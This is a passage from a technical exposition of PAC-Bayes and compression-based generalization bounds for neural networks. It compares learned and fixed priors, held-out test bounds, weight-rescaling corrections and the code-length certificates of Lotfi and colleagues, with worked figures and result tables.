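The optimization also moves the means, so the flat region it finds may not surround the network that ordinary training found. To check this, Dziugaite and Roy drew 10,000 settings of the weights from each posterior and compared their distances from its centre with the original network's, measuring distance relative to the posterior's variances. For true labels, the original network was closer to the centre than all of the draws. This is a lenient test, because in so many dimensions nearly all random draws lie at almost the same large distance from the centre. But it does show that the original network is within the range of the noise, whereas for random labels the means moved much further. The experiment doesn't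 show whether gradient descent tends to find flat regions in general, or why it would. Dziugaite and Roy point to work by Keskar and colleagues, who found that training on large batches leads to sharper minima and worse generalization than training on small ones.

### Training on the bound from the start

Later researchers trained stochastic networks directly on PAC-Bayes bounds, without first training an ordinary network on all the data. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019) proposed two training objectives, one derived from a new bound. They reported a test error of about 1.4% on handwritten digits and a certificate of about 2.3%.

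The new bound addresses the weakness of the square-root form at low error rates. Pinsker's inequality, from which that form follows, has a refined version in which kl(r‖R) is at least (R − r)²/(2R) whenever R exceeds r. This is the stronger of the two when R is below 1/4. Writing c again for the right side of the PAC-Bayes theorem, we get R − r ≤ √(2Rc). This is a quadratic inequality in √R, and solving it gives

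R(Q) ≤ ( √(r(Q) + c/2) + √(c/2) )².

For an empirical risk of 1% and c = 0.001, this quadratic bound gives 1.6%, close to the 1.5% from exact inversion, while the square-root form gives 3.2%. For the digit classifier with a certificate of 16.1%, the quadratic bound is only negligibly better than the square-root form (24.0% instead of 24.4%), because both values are near 1/4, where the two inequalities coincide.

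Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, compared the quadratic objective with the square-root one and with a third, the lambda objective, which Thiemann and colleagues' bound of 2017 supplies. For any λ between 0 and 2, that bound limits the risk to

r(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

The bound holds for all such λ at once, so training can alternate between improving the posterior and improving λ. They also tested an objective from Bayesian deep learning that multiplies the KL divergence by an adjustable factor, which was at most 0.1 in their experiments. Whatever the training objective, they computed the certificate by inverting the kl bound.

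The results below use data-free priors centred on the random initial weights. The task was to classify all ten digits, where random guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for two classes.

| Training objective | Test error, fully connected | Certificate, fully connected | Test error, convolutional | Certificate, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
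| Square-root | 14.1% | 33.0% | 8.7% | 22.8% |
| Quadratic | 9.2% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Lambda | 7.3% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 22.0% |
| Reduced KL penalty | 2.9% | 55.2% | 1.5% | 36.5% |

The choice among the three PAC-Bayes objectives changed the certificate by less than two percentage points but the test error by a factor of about two. The square-root objective overweights the KL divergence when error rates are low, so it kept the posterior closest to the prior and produced the least accurate networks. Reducing the KL penalty made the networks much more accurate but their certificates much worse. Ordinary networks with the same architectures had test errors of 1.5% and 0.9%.

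With a random prior, none of these methods gave a network that was both accurate and tightly certified. The cause is the same as in Hinton and van Camp's experiment, where a network could lower its total training objective by learning very little. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say the KL term is well known to dominate training, and they found that longer training did not make up for a random prior. In their experiments, only priors trained on part of the data gave certificates as low as the 2.3% reported in 2019.

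### Weight symmetries

Some of the divergence comes from differences between weights that don't affect predictions. The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem uses only the losses of the predictors, so the divergence could be measured between distributions over functions instead of weights. The divergence between functions is never larger than the one between weights and could be much smaller, but computing it for a real network is intractable.

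One source of excess divergence is the order of the hidden units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent orderings. Spreading the posterior evenly over all of them gives the same stochastic network. Dziugaite and Roy proved that, if the prior is also unchanged by reordering, this never increases the divergence and reduces it by at most the logarithm of the number of orderings, which is about 3,240 nats for 600 units. They saw no feasible way to compute the reduction, and even the maximum would be small compared with the 118,000 nats that the initial weights would contribute under a prior centred on zero. Centring the prior on the initial weights avoids most of the problem, provided that training rarely reorders the units.

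Rescaling the weights can also increase the divergence without changing the function. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) shows that such rescaling can make the divergence arbitrarily large. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, with one incoming weight and one outgoing weight. If the prior for each weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior for each has mean 1 and variance 1, the divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling the posterior by a factor of 10 raises it to 99 nats, although every prediction stays the same. Rescaling also changes how flat the loss is in each direction, so the function alone doesn't determine flatness.

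Rouchouse and colleagues proved that the usual divergence can be replaced with the smallest value obtainable by rescaling the hidden units. This needs no correction to δ, because rescaling amounts to choosing a different posterior with the same empirical risk. For a normal prior centred on zero, they also gave an algorithm guaranteed to find the best factors. It adjusts one unit at a time, balancing the size of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. When a unit has equally many of each, the best factor is (C/A)^(1/4), where C is the sum of the average squared incoming weights and A is the same sum for the outgoing weights, both adjusted for the current factors of neighbouring units. In the example, C is 200 and A is 0.02, so the best factor is 10, which brings the divergence back to 1 nat.

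They tested the algorithm on digit classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a network with 5.2 million weights that classifies small photographs. The divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. But the starting point was weak, because their priors were centred on zero and their posteriors had the same variance for every weight. Rescaling a normal distribution with independent weights gives another distribution of the same kind, so Dziugaite and Roy's search already included every rescaled version of its posteriors. If that search had found the best posterior of this kind, rescaling could not have improved the bound.

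The divergence might shrink further if the rescaling factors varied at random with the weights, or if the network were described by quantities that rescaling does not change, such as the products of the weights along each path from input to output. Rouchouse and colleagues proved that the resulting divergences are never larger than the one their algorithm finds, but they have no practical way to compute them. Products of normal variables are not normal, and paths that share a weight are not independent, so the divergence no longer splits into a separate term for each weight.

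## Priors learned from data and the comparison with a held-out test

Random initial weights are a poor guess at the trained weights, so a prior centred on them leads to a large KL divergence. A better prior has to be learned from data, which the theorem allows as long as the bound is computed on different examples.

### Splitting the sample

Suppose we divide n examples into a first part of n₁ and a second part of n₂. We train a network on the first part and centre the prior, P₁, on its weights, which makes P₁ a data-dependent prior. We can then train the posterior on all n examples, but we compute its empirical risk, r₂(Q), on the second part alone. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, write out the resulting bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

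kl( r₂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ] / n₂.

The proof is the same as before. Given the first part, P₁ is a fixed distribution, so we can still swap the average over predictors and the average over samples of the second part. But the split makes the denominator smaller. If the two parts are equal, each nat of divergence counts twice as much, so the split tightens the bound only if it cuts the divergence by more than about half.

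Training the prior on part of the data often greatly reduces the divergence, and it can even give a tighter bound than the best prior that ignores the data. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) compared data-dependent priors with an "oracle" prior, the average of the posteriors that training would produce over all possible samples. Computing this average requires knowing the distribution of the data, but it is the best fixed prior on average for bounds that are linear in the empirical risk and the divergence. They proved that for some learning rules a data-dependent prior gives a tighter bound than the oracle does. For example, suppose training ends in one of a million equally good regions of the weights, depending on the sample. A fixed prior has to cover them all, which adds at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, to the divergence on average.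 If the first part of the data already determines the region, a prior trained on it can avoid this penalty.

Alquier credits Matthias Seeger with splitting the sample in this way. Amiran Ambroladze, Emilio Parrado-Hernández and John Shawe-Taylor used data to tighten PAC-Bayes bounds in 2006, and they returned to the method in a longer paper with Shiliang Sun in 2012.

In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid the split by using differential privacy to limit each example's influence on the prior. They trained the prior's mean on the whole training set by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent that adds random noise at each step. As Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out, the privacy guarantee applies to the distribution that this method approaches in the limit, not to the result of a finite number of steps. With strong noise, the network misclassified 12% of test digits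 and had a certified error bound of 21%. Weaker noise lowered the test error to 6% but raised the bound to 65%.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the same architecture with an equal split and got a test error of 2.0% and a certificate of 2.8%. The table compares their random and learned priors for the quadratic objective.

| Network | Prior | KL divergence per example | Certificate | Test error of posterior | Test error of prior's mean |
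|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | random | 0.1383 | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
| Fully connected | learned | 0.0010 | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Convolutional | random | 0.1039 | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| Convolutional | learned | 0.0001 | 1.55% | 1.04% | 1.04% |

They chose the width of the prior and other training settings by comparing certificates, which strictly requires dividing δ among the combinations. The published figures omit this correction. For 1,000 combinations and 30,000 examples, it would raise the 1.55% certificate to about 1.66%.

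Learning the prior from data helps just as much on harder problems. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) computed bounds from the length of a compressed description of the trained network. Replacing a fixed prior with a learned one lowered their error bound from 58.2% to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, from 94.6% to 44.4% on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 categories), and from 93.5% to 40.9% on ImageNet.

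### A test bound on the prior

In the table above, the posteriors with learned priors have the same test error as the prior's mean. Almost all the learning took place during the prior's training, which did not use the PAC-Bayes bound.

Lotfi and colleagues object to data-dependent priors for this reason. Their method could choose how far the final network moved from the prior, and across different splits it often chose not to move at all, or barely. The posterior is then the single network that came out of the first part of the data. Its KL divergence is at most ln D, where D is the number of weights, and this remaining term only pays for having searched over the number of directions in which the weights could move. The bound reduces to

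R ≤ r₂ + √( (ln(D·n₂/δ) + 2) / (2n₂ − 1) ).

This is the Hoeffding bound for a held-out test with a few extra terms. For a network with ten million weights, and with 25,000 examples in the second part of the data, the margin at δ = 0.05 is 2.5 percentage points, whereas the plain Hoeffding margin is 0.8. Lotfi and colleagues also applied the plain bound to networks trained on a fraction of CIFAR-10, and the certificates were at least as good as the data-dependent PAC-Bayes certificates in earlier work.

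They conclude that a bound with a learned prior accounts only for the step from prior to posterior. If that step is tiny, the bound shows only that the prior had a low validation error, which they consider "no explanation for generalization at all". They add that a bound with a fixed prior, unlike one with a learned prior, corresponds to a way of compressing the training data without loss. In Hinton and van Camp's setup of a sender and a receiver, the receiver cannot rebuild a prior trained on labels not yet received.

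In *How Good is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) checked how much the step from a learned prior to a posterior contributes to the guarantee. For 14 published certificates with learned priors, all from work by Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, they calculated the Chernoff test bound for the prior's mean at the same 96.5% confidence. The test bound was tighter in 13 of the 14 cases. For the convolutional digit classifier it was 1.20%, against 1.55% for PAC-Bayes. For Spambase, a collection of emails with 1,840 examples left for the bound, it was 9.4% against 14.0%. The exception was the Electricity dataset, where PAC-Bayes gave 22.3% and the test bound 22.9%. The prior's error there was 22.1%. The posterior had probably improved on that, because otherwise the PAC-Bayes bound would have exceeded the posterior's error by at most 0.2 percentage points,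 which is a very small margin.

These test bounds are partly hypothetical. For the digits, Picard-Weibel and colleagues treated the prior's 1.04% error on the separate test set of 10,000 images as if it had occurred on the 30,000 images in the second part. The posterior's reported empirical risk was 1.27%. If the prior's mean had had that error rate on the 30,000 images, the test bound would have been 1.44%, still below 1.55%. For the six CIFAR-10 results, they also assumed 30,000 or 18,000 examples in the second part, although Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had 25,000 or 15,000. Correcting this raises the test bounds by less than 0.1 percentage points and changes none of the comparisons. The exact binomial calculation would have given slightly tighter test bounds.

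The posterior stays close to the prior partly because the prior is narrow. A wide prior around good weights includes many bad networks, so a tight certificate needs a small variance. But with a small variance, even slight shifts in the means greatly increase the KL divergence between posterior and prior. In a network with ten million weights, moving each mean by 1% of a standard deviation adds 500 nats. With 25,000 examples and an empirical risk of 25%, that alone would raise the certificate to about 34%.

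### What the prior must already contain

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also proved that the best certificate any posterior can achieve depends only on how the empirical risk is distributed under the prior. This distribution describes how much prior probability lies on predictors with no errors, on predictors with a 1% error rate, and so on. The theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, and that do not decrease as the divergence grows. The kl form and Catoni's bound both qualify, but Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound does not, because it also uses the variance of the losses.

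We can group the predictors by how many errors they make on the sample. For any posterior, we can keep the total probability of each group but redistribute it within the group in proportion to the prior. The empirical risk stays the same, because all members of a group make equally many errors. The KL divergence stays the same or falls, because the posterior now matches the prior's proportions within each group. The best posterior therefore only reweights the groups, so the architecture, the number of weights and the data affect the result only through the distribution of error rates under the prior.

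A second theorem shows that shifting prior probability towards predictors with fewer errors never worsens the best certificate. Together, the two results imply that if a prior produced the same distribution of error rates for true and random labels in the random-label experiment, the best certificate would be the same for both. A low certificate on true labels therefore means that the prior already gave enough probability to networks that fit them. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that the usual fixed priors do this for deep networks. In very wide networks with normally distributed random weights, the output becomes insensitive to the input as the number of layers grows.

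The theorem may also explain an odd result. On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the KL divergence was about half as large for a network with 13 layers and 10 million weights as for one with 9 layers and 6 million. They thought individual weights might move less in larger networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that the larger network's learned prior already had a lower error. Moving probability from bad predictors to good ones then gains less, so the best posterior stays closer to the prior. They do not explain why the larger network's prior was better.

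None of this means that a posterior can't improve on its prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example that uses an older and simpler bound of Catoni's, with a constant t > 0 fixed in advance:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + t·[ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] + 1/(8nt).

Suppose there are 500 examples and two predictors, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time. The prior gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average error is 25%, and no test bound on this stochastic prior can be lower than that. With t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the best posterior puts nearly all its probability on the perfect predictor. Its KL divergence from the prior is only about ln 2 nats, and the certificate is 0.007 + 0.030 + 0.025, or 6.2%. The kl form gives 1.5%. If the prior instead consisted of one predictor with an error rate of 10%, its average error would be lower, but the certificate from Catoni's older bound would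 be 15.5%, because there would be no better predictor for the posterior to put probability on.

The posterior in this example succeeds by picking a good predictor from a short list, which a held-out test can also do. Testing both predictors on the 500 examples, with δ divided between them, would certify that the perfect one has an error rate of at most 0.7%. PAC-Bayes is more useful when there are too many candidates to test one by one.

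Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculated that for Catoni's older bound to certify a risk of 1.5% from 60,000 examples, the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to predictors with an error rate below 1.65%. A numerical calculation suggested that it must give ten times as much to predictors with an error rate below 1%. They illustrated how demanding this is with a hypothetical prior that sorts the digits perfectly into 20 clusters and then labels each cluster at random. The chance of getting every label right is about 10⁻²⁰, far below the threshold.

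However, these thresholds come from a loose bound that, like the square-root form, does not tighten when errors are rare. With the kl form, a network with a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ and no errors on 60,000 examples has a certificate of 0.09%. Even a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁹⁰ would be enough for a certificate of 1.5%. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would relax the requirement. Their main theorem also holds for the kl form, but the cluster example does not show that an uninformed prior must fail.

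### When examples are scarce

Defenders of PAC-Bayes usually reply that the split wastes no data, because the posterior can learn from all of it, whereas a test bound on the prior's mean certifies a network trained only on the first part. For the convolutional digit classifier, the extra training data hardly matters, since an ordinary network trained on nearly all the images had a test error of 0.92%, compared with 1.04% for the prior's mean.

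On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a 9-layer network and got a test error of 19.5% with ordinary training on nearly all the data, and 25.2% for a prior trained on half. Training the posterior with the lambda objective lowered the error to 23.1%, and reducing the KL penalty lowered it to 22.0%. But these two posteriors had looser certificates, 37.3% and 86.3%. The tightest certificate for this network and split was 29.0%, for a posterior that was slightly worse than its prior. Training the posterior therefore recovered some of the accuracy lost to the split, but the bound could not certify the improvement.

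Foong and colleagues tested how tight each kind of bound could be with 30 to 60 examples. Each task was to assign one of two labels to a single number. They generated 80,000 such tasks at random and used them to train a separate neural network system for each kind of bound. For PAC-Bayes bounds, the system turned a small dataset into a prior and a posterior; for test bounds, it turned the dataset into a classifier. They compared the results on 1,024 new tasks, varying the share of data used for the prior or for training from 0 to 80%.

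With 40% of the examples used to learn the prior, the best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test bound. The exact binomial test bound was tighter still, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. The two test bounds differ considerably at this sample size. At the 90% confidence that Foong and colleagues used, one error in 18 test examples gives an upper limit on the error rate of 24% by the Chernoff bound and 20% by the binomial calculation. Bounds from the standard PAC-Bayes proof reduce at best to the Chernoff bound when the posterior equals the prior, so even in that case they are looser than the binomial bound.

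The test bound guaranteed a lower error than the PAC-Bayes bound, but the PAC-Bayes posterior had the lower true risk. With the 40% split, its true risk was about half that of the classifier behind the test bound.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They call a learning method self-certified if it uses all the available data both to learn a predictor and to certify it tightly. They took four real datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples and removed up to 98% of each at random. For the self-certified networks, they trained the prior on 50% to 80% of what remained and kept the split with the best certificate. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 90% of the data and computed test bounds on the other 10%.

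On the full datasets, PAC-Bayes and the held-out test gave similar certificates. When at least 75% of the data was removed, PAC-Bayes was clearly tighter. On the two smallest datasets, the test bounds rose to between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 20% on Spambase and below 50% on Bioresponse. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues concluded that self-certified learning had been achieved for small datasets. They attributed their disagreement with Foong and colleagues to differences in data and training methods.

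The size of the test set may explain much of the disagreement. With 98% of Spambase removed, only 92 examples remain, so holding out a tenth gives a test set of 9. Even a network with no errors on 9 examples can't get a certificate below 31% at the 96.5% confidence used here. Holding out half the data would lower this minimum to 7% but leave fewer examples for training. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report similar results with 20% held out, but the best test bound in Foong and colleagues' experiment used 60%. The PAC-Bayes figure for Spambase is also surprisingly low. If the bound is computed on half of the 92 examples, a certificate below 20% requires an empirical risk below 3%, even with a KL divergence of zero. On the full dataset, the prior's mean in Picard-Weibel and colleagues' comparison had a test error of 7.7%.

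When examples are scarce, a more promising approach is to learn only a small set of numbers. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) studied model merging, which builds a new network from a weighted combination of existing networks' parameters. Only the mixing proportions are learned, so the KL divergence can be small even if the networks are huge. When they merged seven versions of an 88-million-parameter image model using 100 labelled examples and a fixed prior, three of the four merging methods gave non-vacuous certificates on all five main test problems.

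The fourth method, which learns separate proportions for each layer, had vacuous certificates until Kim and colleagues trained it on the bound, at first with a fixed prior. They then learned the prior from half of the 100 examples. This improved the certificate from 53.2% to 30.9% for digits, from 74.4% to 48.3% for satellite images and from 75.4% to 59.4% for house numbers, but worsened it from 81.9% to 86.1% for traffic signs and from 66.3% to 75.5% for textures. The test error fell on all five problems, with the largest drop for house numbers, from 57.3% to 30.9%.

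Kim and colleagues also compared PAC-Bayes with a held-out test for a method that learns one proportion per source model. They divided the data equally between the prior and the bound for PAC-Bayes, and between training and testing for the held-out test. With this fairer split, PAC-Bayes usually gave the better certificate, which supports the argument that using all the data helps. However, they describe the test bound as a Chernoff bound, and in Foong and colleagues' experiment PAC-Bayes gave a better certificate than the Chernoff bound but a worse one than the binomial bound.

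Another way to avoid wasting examples is to leave a model unchanged and use all of them to test it. Kim and colleagues compared this approach with merging, using Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and 15 reasoning tasks with 100 examples each. Merging Mistral-7B with related models gave a lower certificate on every task, by 1 to 42 percentage points, and the merged models' certificates ranged from 36% to 92%. However, they had selected these tasks because merging improved on the original model. The comparison therefore shows that a bound can certify such an improvement from 100 examples, but not how often merging would produce one.

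## Compressing the network

A prior chosen without the data can still give some networks more probability than others. One option is to favour networks with short descriptions by giving a network a probability of about 2^(−ℓ) if a file of ℓ bits is enough to rebuild it. The KL divergence then depends only on the file size, so a network has a low certified error bound if it makes few training errors and compresses well.

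### The code-length prior

Suppose we store networks as strings of bits and have a decoder, a program that turns such a string back into a network. The code is self-delimiting if no valid string is the beginning of another, so that the decoder always knows where a file ends. Kraft's inequality states that the lengths of all the valid strings then satisfy

Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1.

To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin, writing down 0 or 1 each time and stopping as soon as the result is a valid string. The probability of ending up with a particular valid string of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). Each run of tosses can produce only one valid string, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

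The same numbers can therefore serve as a prior. If they add up to less than 1, dividing each by the total gives a proper distribution and only raises the probabilities. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that, conversely, any distribution P defines a code in which h takes about log₂(1/P(h)) bits. Choosing a prior and choosing a code therefore amount to the same thing.

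Let the posterior be the single network h that the decoder rebuilds from the file. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) ≤ ℓ(h)·ln 2,

so each bit in the file adds at most 0.69 nats. This is Langford's bound with 2^(−ℓ(h)) as h's share of the failure probability. It certifies an ordinary network with fixed weights, with no need for a stochastic one.

If h makes no errors on n examples, exact inversion gives a certificate of about 1 − 2^(−ℓ/n). That is 50% for a file with one bit per training example and 6.7% for one with a tenth of a bit per example. For 60,000 digits, one bit per example is 7.3 KB (a KB here is 8,192 bits). A network with 431,000 weights takes up about 1,700 KB at 32 bits per weight, so it must shrink by a factor of more than 200 to get a certificate below 50%.

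Most file formats are not self-delimiting, so the code must also include the file's length. Lotfi and colleagues add about 2 log₂ ℓ bits for this, where ℓ is the file's length in bits, or about 23 bits for a 3,000-bit file.

### What belongs in the file

The prior is independent of the sample only if the decoder is independent of it too. The version of the theorem in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) requires us to fix both the set of possible descriptions and the decoder before seeing the data. If we chose the decoder afterwards, we could build the trained network into it and describe that network with a single bit.

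The decoder can be as large as we like, because only the file counts toward the compressed size. The decoder usually contains the architecture, the decompression program and the random initial weights. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) call such extra material a "helper string" in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. It can be anything that doesn't depend on the training examples.

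The compressed file must encode every choice we make after looking at the data. Recording which of H options listed beforehand we chose takes log₂ H bits, so trying 1,000 random seeds and keeping the best adds about 10 bits. As with any PAC-Bayes posterior, the search for the network's weights adds no bits beyond those that describe the result.

### The first compression bounds

Engineers can often compress a trained network with little loss of accuracy, and Arora and colleagues used this fact to bound a network's error. Given a trained network f, they look for a simpler network g that has nearly the same outputs on the training examples. If g has q parameters with v possible values each, it belongs to a class of v^q networks, and the finite-class bound applies. With high probability, the risk of g exceeds f's training error by at most a constant times √(q ln v / n), where the training error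 also counts examples that f classifies correctly by only a small margin. The guarantee covers g, and extending it to f would require showing that the two networks also agree on new inputs.

They studied how noise travels through a network to explain why a simpler g exists. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, noise added at one layer faded as it passed through the layers above. The error from compressing a layer should fade in the same way, so the layer can tolerate a lot of compression. Their algorithm takes the inner products of each weight matrix with a set of random matrices, fixed beforehand, and uses only those products to rebuild an approximate weight matrix.

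By their calculation, this reduces some later layers to about 1% of their original parameters. But one of the earlier layers would need 3.5 million parameters, almost six times as many as it has and far too many for an informative bound with only 50,000 training images. The calculation also leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth, so it doesn't yield a certificate. The result is still many orders of magnitude better than earlier bounds based on the size of the weights, the best of which was about 10¹⁵ for the same network.

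Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, instead ran existing compression methods and measured the size of the resulting files. They pruned the network, setting most of its weights to zero, and rounded the others to a short list of values. The file records the positions and values of the remaining weights. For a digit classifier with 431,000 weights, they kept 1.5% of them and got a file of 8.1 KB.

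They then added noise to the remaining weights, which reduced the effective size to 6.2 KB. As in Dziugaite and Roy's method, a network that tolerates noise has a smaller divergence from the prior. The resulting upper bound on the error rate was 46%.

On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, Zhou and colleagues used MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. They pruned two thirds of its weights and got an effective size of 350 KB, more than two bits per training image. The stochastic network misclassified 35% of the training images, and the bound on its error on new images was 96.5%. This is barely informative, since random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time, but it was the first non-vacuous bound for a realistic network on ImageNet. They estimated that an effective size of 30 KB would be small enough for a sharp bound on a network with a training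 error of 10% and a test error of 30%. With that size and training error, the kl form of the bound gives about 32%.

Overfitting limits how far a network can be compressed. Zhou and colleagues proved that the more a training method overfits on average, the more information its networks must contain. Lotfi and colleagues give a simple counting argument for the extreme case of random labels. A network that reproduces all the labels of a dataset also describes those labels, and there are far more ways to label 50,000 images than there are short files. With ten categories, almost every random labelling therefore takes about 20 KB to describe, or 3.3 bits per image. A network that has memorized such labels can't be compressed much below that size, and at that size its certificate is vacuous.

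### Training a network that compresses well

Lotfi and colleagues changed the training itself so that it would produce a network with a short description. They start from D random weights, θ₀, and allow only changes of the form

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only w. The decoder can regenerate θ₀ and P from the random seed, so the file doesn't have to contain them. Chunyuan Li and colleagues had introduced this kind of training in 2018 to measure how many dimensions a network needs for a given task. The best certificates came from 1,000 dimensions for handwritten digits, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for CIFAR-100.

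P becomes unwieldy for large networks. If a network has a million weights and we use 10,000 dimensions, P has ten billion entries. Lotfi and colleagues therefore build P from two much smaller random matrices, which in this example have 1,000 rows and 100 columns each. Each entry of P is the product of one entry from each matrix. In their tests, networks trained about as well with this matrix as with a fully random one, and much faster.

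The next step is quantization, which restricts each number in w to one of L values, called levels. Seven levels were enough for the digits. Training adjusts the levels along with w. Rounding to the nearest level has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened.

Arithmetic coding then gives shorter codes to more common levels. If level k makes up a share p_k of the numbers in w, the average number of bits per number is close to the entropy, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k. Seven equally common levels take 2.81 bits per number. If one level made up 70% of the numbers and the other six 5% each, the average would be only 1.66 bits. The file also has to contain the value of each level, in 16 bits, and its frequency, in about log₂ d bits. The total length is therefore at most

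ℓ = ⌈dH⌉ + L(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Recording the choice of settings adds 10 more bits, because Lotfi and colleagues searched over up to 720 combinations: up to 4 learning rates for the quantization step, 18 values of d, 5 numbers of levels and 2 ways of initializing the levels. Their list doesn't include the architecture, although they found that a small convolutional network gave better bounds than a ResNet. Even a choice among 1,000 architectures would add only another 10 bits.

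### The digit classifier in 3,000 bits

For the digit classifier, d is 1,000 and L is 7. The numbers in w take at most 2,808 bits, and the levels and their frequencies take 182. With the small charges for the file length and the settings, the total is about 3,000 bits, in line with the 0.38 KB that Lotfi and colleagues report. Multiplying by ln 2 gives about 2,100 nats, and dividing by the 60,000 training examples gives

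2,100 / 60,000 = 0.035.

The confidence term adds less than 0.001. If the compressed network has a training error of about 4%, exact inversion of the kl form gives the published certificate of 11.6%, while the square-root form would give about 17%. Lotfi and colleagues used a version of Catoni's bound, which is nearly as tight as the kl form here.

The divergence is less than half of the 5,144 nats that Dziugaite and Roy needed for a problem with only two classes. Training errors now account for most of the certificate. With no training errors, a file of the same size would have given a certificate of 3.4%.

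Lotfi and colleagues also tried pruning instead of the random subspace, with the same quantization and coding. The file for the digit classifier grew to 6.5 KB and the error bound rose to 47.9%. For CIFAR-10, they could prune only about half of the weights before accuracy dropped sharply, which left a 57.8 KB file and a vacuous bound.

### Results without pretraining

The table gives certificates for five image datasets, using priors that do not depend on the training data. FashionMNIST consists of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The training errors are calculated from the file sizes and certificates using the kl form. The best earlier certificates come from Zhou and colleagues for ImageNet and from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' method for the other datasets.

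| Dataset | File size | Implied training error | Certificate | Best earlier certificate | Certificate with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.38 KB | 4% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.8 KB | 16% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 32% | 58.2% | 89.9% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 63% | 94.6% | 100% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 73% | 93.5% | 96.5% | – |

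The certified error bounds for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 are well below the 90% error rate of random guessing. The bounds for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are only slightly below the error rates of guessing, which are 99% for CIFAR-100 and 99.9% for ImageNet.

The ImageNet result is less of an advance than it appears from the certificates. Zhou and colleagues certified a network with an effective size of 350 KB that got about two thirds of the training images right. The 46.3 KB network gets only about a quarter of them right. Its certificate is lower because the smaller file lowers the bound by more than the extra errors raise it, but few people would choose it as a classifier.

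Zhang and Louis (2025) make a related criticism in *Position*. They found that the quantized network's training error is large and rises towards its test error as the training set grows. They argue that the bound is tight mainly because of this error, so it may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reasons the original network generalizes. The training errors implied above support this argument on the harder datasets, since ordinary networks can fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Zhang and Louis also object that the KL divergence stays nearly constant as the number of examples grows, so it is insensitive to how much there is to learn. This near-constancy is less surprising, because d and L largely determine the length of the file. When Lotfi and colleagues chose d separately for each dataset, harder tasks did get longer files.

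The method also favours small networks. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found that wider networks compressed by a larger factor but still had slightly larger compressed files. The best certificate came from a network with slightly more weights than there were training images, although larger networks usually generalize better. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of problem to describing the weights directly, and its code for language models describes the training process instead.

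### Starting from a pretrained network

Practitioners often take a network already trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own task. In the subspace method, the pretrained weights replace the random θ₀, so the decoder contains the whole pretrained network and the file describes only the change, Pw. The bound remains valid as long as the pretraining didn't use the examples on which we compute it. If the pretraining data had included the CIFAR-10 training images and their labels, the decoder would depend on the sample and the certificate would be invalid, however short the file.

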